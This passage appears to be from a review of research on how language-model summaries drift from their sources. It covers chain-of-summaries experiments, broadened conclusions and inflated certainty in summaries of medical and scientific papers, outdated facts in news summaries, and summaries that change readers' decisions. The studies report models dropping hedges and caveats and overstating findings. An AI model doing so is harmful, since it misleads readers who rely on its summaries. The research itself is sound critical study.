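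The ranking also depended on wording. In one case, replacing "simple" in the source with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries, although the meaning stayed the same. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, success fell to between 59% and 62%. This sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for studying drift, because a good summary often uses different words from its source. The test set also had only 80 pairs, 12 of which had construction errors, although excluding those 12 barely changed the main result.

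The method also needs someone to specify which fact to test. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) addressed this for hospital records in *OmitEHR*. They trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to learn which sentences from a patient's notes usually appear in the summary. The program then flags important sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. For 25 hospital admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among those the program flagged, compared with 3.3 among those flagged by a system built entirely on a language model.

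These counts don't show why a model left something out. A program that learns from what clinicians usually include may also have trouble with findings that are important because they are unusual, and those are the most exposed to drift.

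## What happens when models summarize each other's summaries

One model might condense a news report, a second rewrite it and a third adapt it for a different audience before a person sees it. Researchers have studied such chains by using Bartlett's method with language models in place of people.

### Human experiments rerun on ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave material from five earlier experiments with people to the version of ChatGPT that was public in January 2023. They asked for a shorter version of each story, adding that "if necessary you can omit some information". They then gave ChatGPT its own summary with the same request, and did the same with the summary that produced. They ran five of these three-step chains per experiment and counted the details that remained.

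| Material | Details that survived better | Approximate difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Those matching gender stereotypes, over those contradicting them | 6 points |
| A flight to Australia | Negative events, over positive ones | 12 points |
| A student's day | Social information, over nonsocial | 32 points |
| Reports on consumer products | Threats, over other statements | 52 points |
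| Invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive details, over others | 8 points |

Drift toward the prior would produce the stereotype result, but the effect is small, and it shows only which details survived, not whether ChatGPT rewrote any. The myth results suggest the opposite. In one myth, the hairs of a character's chin become spiders. This contradicts how hair normally behaves, yet details of this kind were in the group that survived better. However, a model trained on many myths may expect bodies to turn into animals in that genre, so these details could also fit its prior.

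Usefulness explains the threat result better than expectation does. The product reports were presented as help for a friend who wanted to buy the product, so a warning that a running shoe can cause sprained ankles was worth keeping whether or not the model expected it.

The closest thing to drift came from ambiguous details. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he may be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such details negatively, as people had. Since the story doesn't say which is true, its interpretation came from the model's expectations, perhaps with some influence from the story's other unpleasant events.

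ChatGPT favored stereotypical details from the first summary onward, whereas in Kashima's human chains those details gained the advantage only later. ChatGPT also kept gossip better than other social information, which people had not done.

Most of the change happened in the first step, and the story stayed broadly the same after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to reveal these biases. The plateau also suggests that ChatGPT's first summary shortened the story to a length that left little more to cut. If each retelling had moved the story part of the way toward the model's expectations, the story should have kept changing, though three steps are too few to reveal a gradual drift.

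Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to show most of the same biases, apart from gender stereotypes, since developers have little reason to train the others out. The later chain experiments described here measured other properties, but one, on emotions, had partly different results.

### Where long chains settle

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, starting from 20 human-written texts. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. At every step, a program scored the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

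The researchers wanted to know whether chains with different starting points head for the same value, which they call an attractor. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value in the original text:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, *I* / (1 − *s*). This is the attractor's position, and its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* is 600 and *s* is 0.4 for length in characters. A text of 500 characters would grow to 800 after 50 steps and 920 after another 50, while a text of 2,000 would shrink to 1,400 and then 1,160. Both approach 1,000, and the attractor's strength is 0.6.

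Xu and Griffiths' formula for retold numbers has the same form, with the prior mean in place of the attractor. But Perez and colleagues measure strength over 50 retellings, so a weak pull at each retelling can look strong. If each one removed 1% of the remaining distance to the attractor, the strength would be about 0.4.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Of the properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

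A straight line can have only one attractor, but with the two Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two values. A fitted attractor could therefore lie between them, where few texts ended up.

These attractors also aren't necessarily beliefs. Perez and colleagues define them as the values where a repeated process settles, partly to avoid assuming that models have priors as people do. None of the four properties shows what a text claims. A report of the salt trial could change from "more strokes" to "fewer strokes" and keep the same length and reading difficulty.

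One comparison suggests that style causes part of the effect. The researchers tested two models before and after the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Both versions of each model should know roughly the same facts, but the fine-tuned versions settled on shorter, more difficult texts and had a stronger pull toward low toxicity.

### Translation back and forth

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked whether facts survived repeated translation. Two small open models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split each result into separate claims and compared them with the original.

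In one chain through Thai, the original sentence was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50 rounds, the rock had hit the bus, which received $50,000 in compensation, and there was an explosion. After 100 rounds, a small car received the compensation.

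Some of this looks like Bartlett's rationalization. Translation errors first produced a nonsensical bus that shed a rock. Later versions turned it into a vehicle that a rock had damaged, whose owner might well receive compensation. But the story didn't need an explosion to make sense, and a single example can't show whether the changes had a general direction.

Facts in news articles disappeared about four to five times as fast when the articles were translated through Thai as through French. A model presumably has the same beliefs about lorries whichever language it translates through, so the difference suggests translation errors. In the Bayesian theory, such noise affects how quickly a chain reaches the prior but not where it ends. Comparing the final stories from the Thai and French chains would have tested this, but Mohamed and colleagues measured only the distance from the original.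 They also found that less random word choice and stricter instructions reduced the distortion.

### One news story, 100 retellings

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is the most detailed study of chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received only the previous message and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

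The first text was an invented 195-word news article about Riverside, a city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 survived to the end, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. The dates survived 35% of the time, and the council's 6–3 vote survived 30% of the time. Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within three steps.

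The final messages averaged about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains compressed the article rather than replacing its content, because the text became much shorter but stayed on the same subject. The original had about 13 of the tracked details per 100 words and the final versions had nearly 18, which supports their conclusion because it shows the model hadn't filled the space with generic material. But their method doesn't distinguish deleted details from altered ones. If a summary had changed 35 new jobs to 50, the original detail would have counted as lost.

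The article was invented, so Gemini had no prior beliefs about its particular facts that could explain the losses. The model could still have had general expectations about which parts of a news story matter.

The researchers also suggest that losing hedges makes tentative claims sound certain. The article quotes a councilman, Robert Tran, who voted against the plan because its cost was likely to rise. If a summary drops "likely" but keeps the rise in cost, the increase sounds certain. But the tracked claims disappeared about as fast as the hedges, so in many chains his whole objection may have disappeared. That would make the article more one-sided without making any sentence more certain.

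### Certainty, viewpoints and emotions

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty directly, using ten short texts they wrote about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the connection "speculative", and the most assertive called weight loss "a biological certainty". On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 in assertiveness. After 100 steps, they had converged from both ends of that range to close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

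This is the clearest convergence in any of these experiments, and it has two possible explanations. Gemini may write about everything with moderate confidence, or it may be moderately confident that sweeteners help people lose weight and move every text toward that view. All ten texts were about the same topic, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The other experiments give less reason to suspect that the models' beliefs cause the drift. One text described three views on data privacy and attributed each to people who hold it. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and the text often read like a guide to the subject, with numbered lists and advice. But it became only slightly more partisan, with the average score rising from 1.04 to 1.88 on a scale from 1 (balanced) to 5 (openly prescriptive).

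The researchers also used texts that gave four arguments about a policy, two on each side. One policy was allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other was inviting a controversial speaker to a university. The summaries kept 25% of the key terms from arguments that people usually find persuasive and 14% from weaker ones. They kept about the same share from each side, 19% and 20%. When models summarized each argument on its own, the persuasive ones lost most of their advantage, so that advantage came mainly from competition for space.

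The emotion experiment used social media posts about changing jobs. Angry, anxious and joyful posts mostly kept their main emotion through 100 retellings, but only 4% of the disgusted posts did, and most became hopeful. The researchers then asked Gemini to pass the final message to a human reader instead of another AI. The share of anxious posts that were still mainly anxious fell from 96% after the 100 retellings to 27%, and more than half became hopeful. Gemini's knowledge was the same in both cases, so a habit of sounding encouraging to people explains the change better than a belief about job changes.

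These results differ from the negative bias found in the early version of ChatGPT. Gemini preserved anger and anxiety when writing for other models, but the negative posts all became less negative on average. The difference could come from newer training methods, or from comparing events in a story with the mood of a personal post.

### How people read the final versions

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or a version that had gone through the chain and a final rewrite for a human reader. People who read the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% of the questions for those who read the retold version. Almost nobody in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had opposed it. Yet 88% of them knew what share of residents supported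 it, even though percentages usually disappeared early in the chains. They may have read a version that happened to keep that figure.

People also rated the retold sweetener texts as more credible. On a seven-point scale, ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. But the originals were deliberately overcautious or overstated, so an ordinary rewrite by a human editor might have raised their scores too. The increase in credibility didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners.

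People rated the text about the university speaker as less fair to both sides, with the score falling from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Their support for inviting the speaker barely changed, but they were less confident in their opinion.

### How much depends on the instruction

Asking a model to share "the important parts" encourages it to leave things out, so these chains may partly measure how well it follows the instruction. Two other studies required models to pass on everything.

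*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human groups, reran a telephone game that Liu and colleagues had published in 2025. Each chain passed a text through 15 copies of GPT-3.5. The original instruction was to relay the message "as accurately as possible". The rerun added chains without this phrase and chains instructed to be as inaccurate as possible.

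The messages moved away from the original text significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy was not significant (*p* = 0.079), but it was close enough to the usual threshold that a real difference may exist. The researchers measured overall similarity in meaning, which doesn't show what the messages moved toward.

*The PIMMUR Principles* raises two further objections to such games. The first is that models only rephrase the text in front of them, while people pass on what they remember. The second is that a model that recognizes a telephone game might distort the message because that is what happens in telephone games. When the researchers showed current models the instructions from 576 simulation studies of many kinds, the models correctly guessed the purpose 65% of the time.

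Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short work briefs with 12 invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. The models had to pass on the complete brief six times. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97% of the facts survived in every message format tested. With a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 61% and 82% survived.

A strong model can therefore relay facts almost perfectly when told to keep them all. Gemini's heavy losses over the first 20 steps probably came more from being asked for "important parts" than from an inability to copy, although the models and texts also differed.

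### Do models repair errors or pass them on?

Bayesian readers treat a surprising message as a possible mistake. If models do the same, a chain of summaries might correct false information but also change a true finding that is unexpected. To test whether errors survive, Zeng changed a task owner's name halfway through a chain. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in chains without the change. The error didn't noticeably damage the other 11 facts.

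That result is weak evidence about whether models repair errors, because no model could have repaired this one. The owner was an invented person, and nothing else in the brief revealed the right name. Zeng also made the change only in chains of the small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would behave differently. A better test would use an error that a model could recognize, such as Kilimanjaro in place of Everest. In Li and colleagues' single-step experiments, models did restore some true names of this kind.

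A chain can also fail because its messages never contained the right answer. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had six recent models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. In a typical game, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and has to work out what they do. One life is too short to do this, so each player left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which is enough to state all the rules of a game.

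After eight players, the chain did about as well as a single player who remembered everything from four lives. The notes tended to collect guesses about what had ended each life. In a variation, the note writer could read the full record of all earlier lives, but the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of what the chain had lost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of rules stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%.

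Summarizing earlier summaries was therefore more damaging than the length limit. The games used made-up words, so the models couldn't have known the rules from training, and the loss of those rules isn't evidence that the notes moved toward any particular belief. Writing each summary from the original should also help against drift, because the summary is then only one step away from it.

People may manage such chains better. Liu modelled the games on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the people played different games, and each had two lives instead of one.

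### How the results compare with the theory

Under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, the starting text eventually stops affecting a long chain. The sweetener texts nearly reached that point after 100 steps, when the originally assertive ones averaged 4.54 and the originally cautious ones 4.29. In Xu and Griffiths' model, a pull that removed only 2% of the remaining distance at each step would leave a gap of about this size.

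The results for the library article were quite different. Every chain still mentioned Riverside after 100 steps, so the chains had kept some information from their starting point. The theorem allows for this when copying is perfect. Gemini seems to have copied the city's name that reliably while adjusting the level of certainty.

Some details disappeared almost immediately, while others were so central to the story that the model nearly always repeated them. The number of remaining details fell from 26 to about nine in 20 steps, then leveled off. If all the details had been equally likely to disappear at each step, almost none would have been left after 100 steps.

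Facts lost in these chains also stayed lost, whereas the chains of salt notes could regain a lost finding. Gemini could not recover the number of new jobs because the city was invented, and asking it to write for a human reader restored almost none of the missing facts. With a famous event, a later model could restore a missing fact from its own knowledge, so chains that start from real news might end differently.

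### Belief or default style?

Most of the convergence in these experiments looks like a default style. It was in length, tone, structure and certainty, and it changed with the instruction, the audience and fine-tuning. But the experiments were unlikely to show drift toward what the model already believes, because they mostly used invented stories, matters of opinion or measures that didn't depend on what the text claimed.

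A better test would take a cautious and a confident version of each matched salt report and run both through long chains of summaries. Every summary would have to include the main finding, and researchers would score the finding and its certainty separately. They would also test a fact the model is sure of and a trial of an invented drug.

| Starting text | Ending if chains move toward the model's beliefs | Ending if chains move toward a default style |
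|---|---|---|
| The trial confirmed more strokes | Fewer strokes | More strokes, with moderate confidence |
| The trial confirmed fewer strokes | Fewer strokes, as confidently as the model believes it | Fewer strokes, with moderate confidence |
| Water might possibly boil at 100°C at sea level | It does, with near certainty | It generally does, with moderate confidence |
| An invented drug definitely prevents strokes | Low confidence, as the model knows nothing about the drug | It prevents strokes, with moderate confidence |

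Both explanations could be partly right, with beliefs affecting the finding and style affecting the wording. To test whether beliefs matter, researchers could adapt Xu and Griffiths' fish experiment. They would train one copy of a model on articles in which cutting salt prevents strokes and another on articles in which cutting salt causes them, all in the same style. If the two copies' chains of summaries then ended with different findings, beliefs would be the cause of the difference.

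Varying the length of the chain would also help show whether GPT-4o is equally likely to restore any altered name or mainly restores famous ones. After same-type swaps, it restored the true name in about 10% of the cases where it mentioned either name. If it had a 10% chance of restoring each altered name at every step, only about a third of the altered names would remain after ten steps. But if that 10% consists of names so famous that GPT-4o nearly always corrects them, it would restore them in the first summary and leave the others unchanged, however long the chain.

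## Drift in summaries of real science, medicine and news

The earlier experiments used swapped names and invented articles, which let researchers control what a source contained. Real documents give them less control, but they are what people ask models to summarize. Most of these documents agree with the model's existing beliefs, yet a summary can still change their findings. Researchers have most often studied changes in how broadly and how firmly a summary states a finding. These changes could come from the model's beliefs or from its usual way of writing.

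### Broader conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that went further than the original. A summary might apply a result to a whole category of people instead of just the participants, change it from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into advice.

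For example, one abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were twice as high for the summaries as for the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models on the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of these contained a broad conclusion, so a model had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one. To correct for this, the table gives each change as a share of the abstracts in which it could occur. The last column shows the results when the researchers also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

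| Model | Narrow conclusion became broad | Broad conclusion became narrow | Narrow became broad, accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 10% | 91% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 15% | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | 25% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 10% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 15% | 10% |

The figures for narrowing are rough because they rest on 20 abstracts, but LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o were clearly more likely to broaden conclusions than to narrow them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed conclusions at about the same rate, as a model making random errors would.

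Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received the request, although it seems to have made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less likely to draw one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have prompted models to produce them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. The request also didn't mention tense or scope, so a model could have followed it just by getting the drug and the disease right.

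Experts had summarized each of the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. This comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that an abstract is an unusually strict standard for judging summaries. Scientists word abstracts cautiously and then draw wider conclusions in the discussion section. Readers also expect a summary to explain what the results mean. On this view, some of the broader wording in AI summaries is ordinary inference.

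That is a fair point about many of the smaller changes, such as a shift from "lowered" to "lowers", but it doesn't explain the results for the full articles, which include the authors' own discussion. There, the odds of a broad conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles themselves. Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, using Peters and Chin-Yee's paper as the source, and their summaries did not reliably make the same kinds of generalization. One paper is a very small test, but current models may well do better than the models in the table.

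Specialists can rate AI summaries as about as correct as human ones. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, had specialists rate answers to clinical questions without knowing who had written them. Out of 10 for correctness, answers by other specialists averaged 9.14, Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12 and GPT-4o 8.16. The raters took off points for invented or misread findings, but may not have done so for broad wording. They also share their field's expectations, so a summary that drifted toward those expectations could have looked correct to them.

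The models' beliefs about medicine are a poor explanation for most of the overgeneralization. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet presumably contain much the same medical knowledge, yet ChatGPT-4o broadened more than three times as many conclusions. Models also broadened findings of no effect. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to the present tense, writing that it "does not significantly increase" them.

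In the contrary salt trial, the same habit would turn "participants who cut their salt had more strokes" into "cutting salt causes strokes". That summary would be further from what the model believes than the original sentence. Models might still broaden expected findings more readily than unexpected ones, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure what each model expected.

### Firmer claims

A summary can also state a finding more firmly than its source without applying it to more people. Belem, Wu and colleagues measured this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), using 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. In one case, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

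Five models paraphrased the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. An LLM judge then compared each original with its rewrite, in both orders, and decided which sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with each other about this, but the judge was closer to their average opinion than a typical individual was.

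The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the stated certainty. Each ratio is the number of times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it, averaged over the two tasks.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Science: ratio | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: for patients | Radiology: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 0.9 | 26% | 13% | 3.0 |
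| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 1.5 | 29% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 1.7 | 24% | 27% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 2.0 | 31% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 1.0 | 38% | 26% | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology, and the full-size GPT-5.4 did the same in news-style rewrites, lowering it in about 31% of them and raising it in 15%.

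With the scientific findings, all models but GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also made about 20% of the already confident sentences more confident, so the models were not just moving every sentence toward moderate confidence. In the chain experiments on artificial sweeteners, by contrast, cautious and assertive texts met near the middle of the scale.

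Results were similar for longer texts. When models rewrote or summarized 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the original, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full radiology findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of matched claims. Belem and colleagues had not checked the version of their scoring used for longer texts against human judgments, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

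With repeated paraphrasing, nearly all the change in the science text came in the first rewrite, but the models kept making the radiology sentences more certain over five rounds. The share of radiology sentences that Claude Haiku had made more certain than the original grew from 20% to 40%. In most models, the share made less certain stayed about the same. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words, which left more for later rewrites to remove. If two or three words mark a diagnosis as doubtful, the rewrites may remove them one at a time.

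#### Comparison with human reporting

People who report on science also make claims firmer. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated in the media. When they applied their own judge to published news versions of the same findings, it detected a change in certainty, in either direction, in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news-style rewrites.

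The journalists may have worked from the whole paper and other sources, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that the models both copy and exaggerate a habit of science news. Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano usually kept the researchers' "We find" and changed the stated certainty less often.

#### A test of belief

Belem and colleagues also tested whether the models' beliefs caused the changes, which few studies of real documents do. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how certain they were. If beliefs were the cause, the models should have strengthened claims they supported and weakened claims they opposed. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

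This is good evidence that belief doesn't explain most certainty inflation. It is weaker evidence about claims like the one in the salt trial. Models may have no strong opinion on most specialized findings, and the few they strongly disagree with would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of claims.

The result also counts against one explanation that Belem and colleagues suggest for the difference between the two fields, that models may change scientific claims more because their training included similar claims but nothing about an individual patient's X-ray. Familiarity could still matter without belief, because a model may replace "may be associated with" with a more common phrase about the same subject.

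### News from after a model's training

It is hard to tell what a model learned about a specialized scientific finding, but much easier to tell what it learned about who holds a public office. If someone takes office after a model's training data ends, the model's information about that office must be out of date. If an article names the new holder and the summary names the previous one, the summary has drifted toward what the model learned in training.

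Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, tested the older summarizer PEGASUS on BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose roles had changed after 2019. One CNN article from 2021 began with "President Joe Biden", but the summary read "Vice President Joe Biden".

How often this happened depended on the summaries PEGASUS had learned from. A version trained on BBC summaries put outdated information into 40% of its summaries of the later BBC articles. A version trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries did so in 4% of its summaries of the later CNN articles. Both versions had the same general training, so outdated knowledge alone can't explain the tenfold difference. Cheang and colleagues attribute it to the BBC summaries, which they say teach models to add facts that aren't in the article.

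A simpler model trained only on the BBC summaries, with no general training, still produced outdated information 33% of the time, so much of the problem came from phrases in those summaries. For example, PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" when summarizing a 2020 article about Boris Johnson's response to the coronavirus. Theresa May had replaced Cameron in 2016, so his name was already out of date before 2020. The BBC training articles ran from 2010 to 2017, and "Prime Minister David Cameron" was a stock phrase for most of that period. These summaries drifted toward a prior, but the prior seems to have partly reflected which words usually appeared together.

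Those error rates are now out of date. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a more recent test with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. 31% of the answers had significant problems with sourcing, the most common kind, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

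The assistants were answering questions from sources they found themselves, not summarizing a text they had been given, so many of their errors are hard to interpret. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. These answers could have come from training data that ended too early or from an old web page. Copilot's claim that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" did come from an outdated source, a BBC article from 2006.

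The clearest case is Gemini's answer to a question from Radio France. The answer presented Donald Trump's return to the presidency as only a possibility months after he had taken office, even though it cited a White House page with the correct information. This is the error we would expect from a model trained before the election. But the claim may have come from another page that Gemini found and didn't cite.

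Copilot's answer about the pope was odder, because it also said that Francis had died on April 21. It had evidently picked up the new fact without changing the old one. A summary with the same fault would report an event correctly and then describe the world as if it hadn't happened. A check that looked only for the pope's death would have missed the error.

### Summaries and decisions

A summary may change a reader's decision even if every fact in it is right. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries changed a text's tone. Four models from before 2025 summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each original and summary positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of the summaries.

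Hardly any interviews went from positive to negative or the reverse. Most changes began or ended at neutral. In the interviews, these changes went both ways, and with GPT-3.5, 8.6% went from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. Small differences in wording could cause such changes in texts near the border between two labels. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models seem to tend to tone down enthusiasm. A belief about the products is a less likely reason, because the models would have had to believe that a wide range of electronics was worse than its buyers said.

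The labels may also be wrong. One customer who was returning a Samsung tablet wrote that it was fun and useful but had too little storage. The labelling model labelled the review neutral and its summary negative. But the summary kept the praise, the complaint and the decision to return the tablet, so the framing may not have changed.

That paper had no experiment with readers. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on decisions, using models as the readers. GPT-5.4-mini cut 300 quarterly company filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors to about 4% of their length each. Two other models then read either the full text or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were bad, neutral or good.

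Readers reached a different judgment from the summary than from the full text for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Rereading the full text changed the judgment only 7.0% and 5.7% of the time, so most of these changes came from the summaries. Allowing longer summaries brought the readers' probabilities closer to those from the full text, but the judgments still changed more often than when readers reread the full text.

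Much of the effect came from what the summaries left out. Facts that put a headline result in context, such as a caveat or a comparison with the previous year, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases, compared with only 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts from the filing. The summaries compressed the filings selectively, removing qualifications more readily than headline results.

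Some models' summaries also made the readers more optimistic about the companies, and others made them more pessimistic. A model's opinion of a company could cause this, but so could a general preference for good or bad news. Replacing the company's name with an invented one would help separate the two, because any tilt that comes from a model's opinion of Lockheed Martin, for instance, should disappear when the model can't tell whose results it is summarizing. Details in the text could still give the company away, as they did in the altered article about Turkey.

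There is less evidence about human readers. According to Lee and colleagues, a later paper by Alessa and colleagues, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that text written by language models shifted people's purchase decisions. In the tests with texts from 100-step chains, readers' opinions of a text changed more than what they were willing to do or support. Purchase decisions are easier to influence than political opinions, and reviews often supply most of what a buyer knows about a product.

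Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial system that ranks companies by their expected stock returns. Judging by the gains they report for a better method, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about 13% weaker with ordinary summaries than with the original documents. Actual returns don't depend on how any model interprets the text, so a quirk of the models that read the summaries can't explain this loss.

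### Separating belief from habit in real documents

A model's habit of overstating findings can look like drift toward its beliefs when only the errors in its summaries are examined. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 published findings, of which it believes 900 and doubts 100, and makes 30% of each group sound more certain than the source did. It has strengthened 270 findings it believes and 30 it doubts. Someone who examined only those 300 errors would find that nine in ten had moved toward the model's beliefs, although the beliefs had no influence on them.

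Comparing the rates in the two groups avoids this mistake, but it requires knowing which findings the model believed. Expected and unexpected findings also differ in other ways. A surprising result may come from a small early study whose authors hedged it heavily, which gives a model more hedges to remove. The model would then strengthen surprising claims more often, which could hide a real tendency to favor claims it believes.

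Matched pairs of documents, like those of Zahraei and colleagues, remove such differences, but someone has to write at least one document in each pair. With news, researchers can keep the real text and vary the model's belief instead. They could give the same article about a new president to two otherwise similar versions of a model, one trained before the election and one after it, as in the proposed test with two copies of a model trained on opposite claims about salt. If the model's beliefs cause the error, only the older version should name the previous president.

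## Where the override comes from and what reduces it

Researchers can look for the cause of a distortion by changing one thing about a model and seeing whether the distortion changes too. They have changed models' training, internal activity, instructions and the way they pick words. A change that makes summaries more faithful is also a possible remedy.

### Stages of training

A chatbot starts as a base model that has only learned to predict text. Developers train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in preference training, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark one of each pair as better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

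Zahraei and colleagues measured the FaithGap after each training stage in four open models. The FaithGap is the difference between a model's faithfulness to documents it agrees with and its faithfulness to matched documents it disagrees with. The final stage rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After final stage |
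|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
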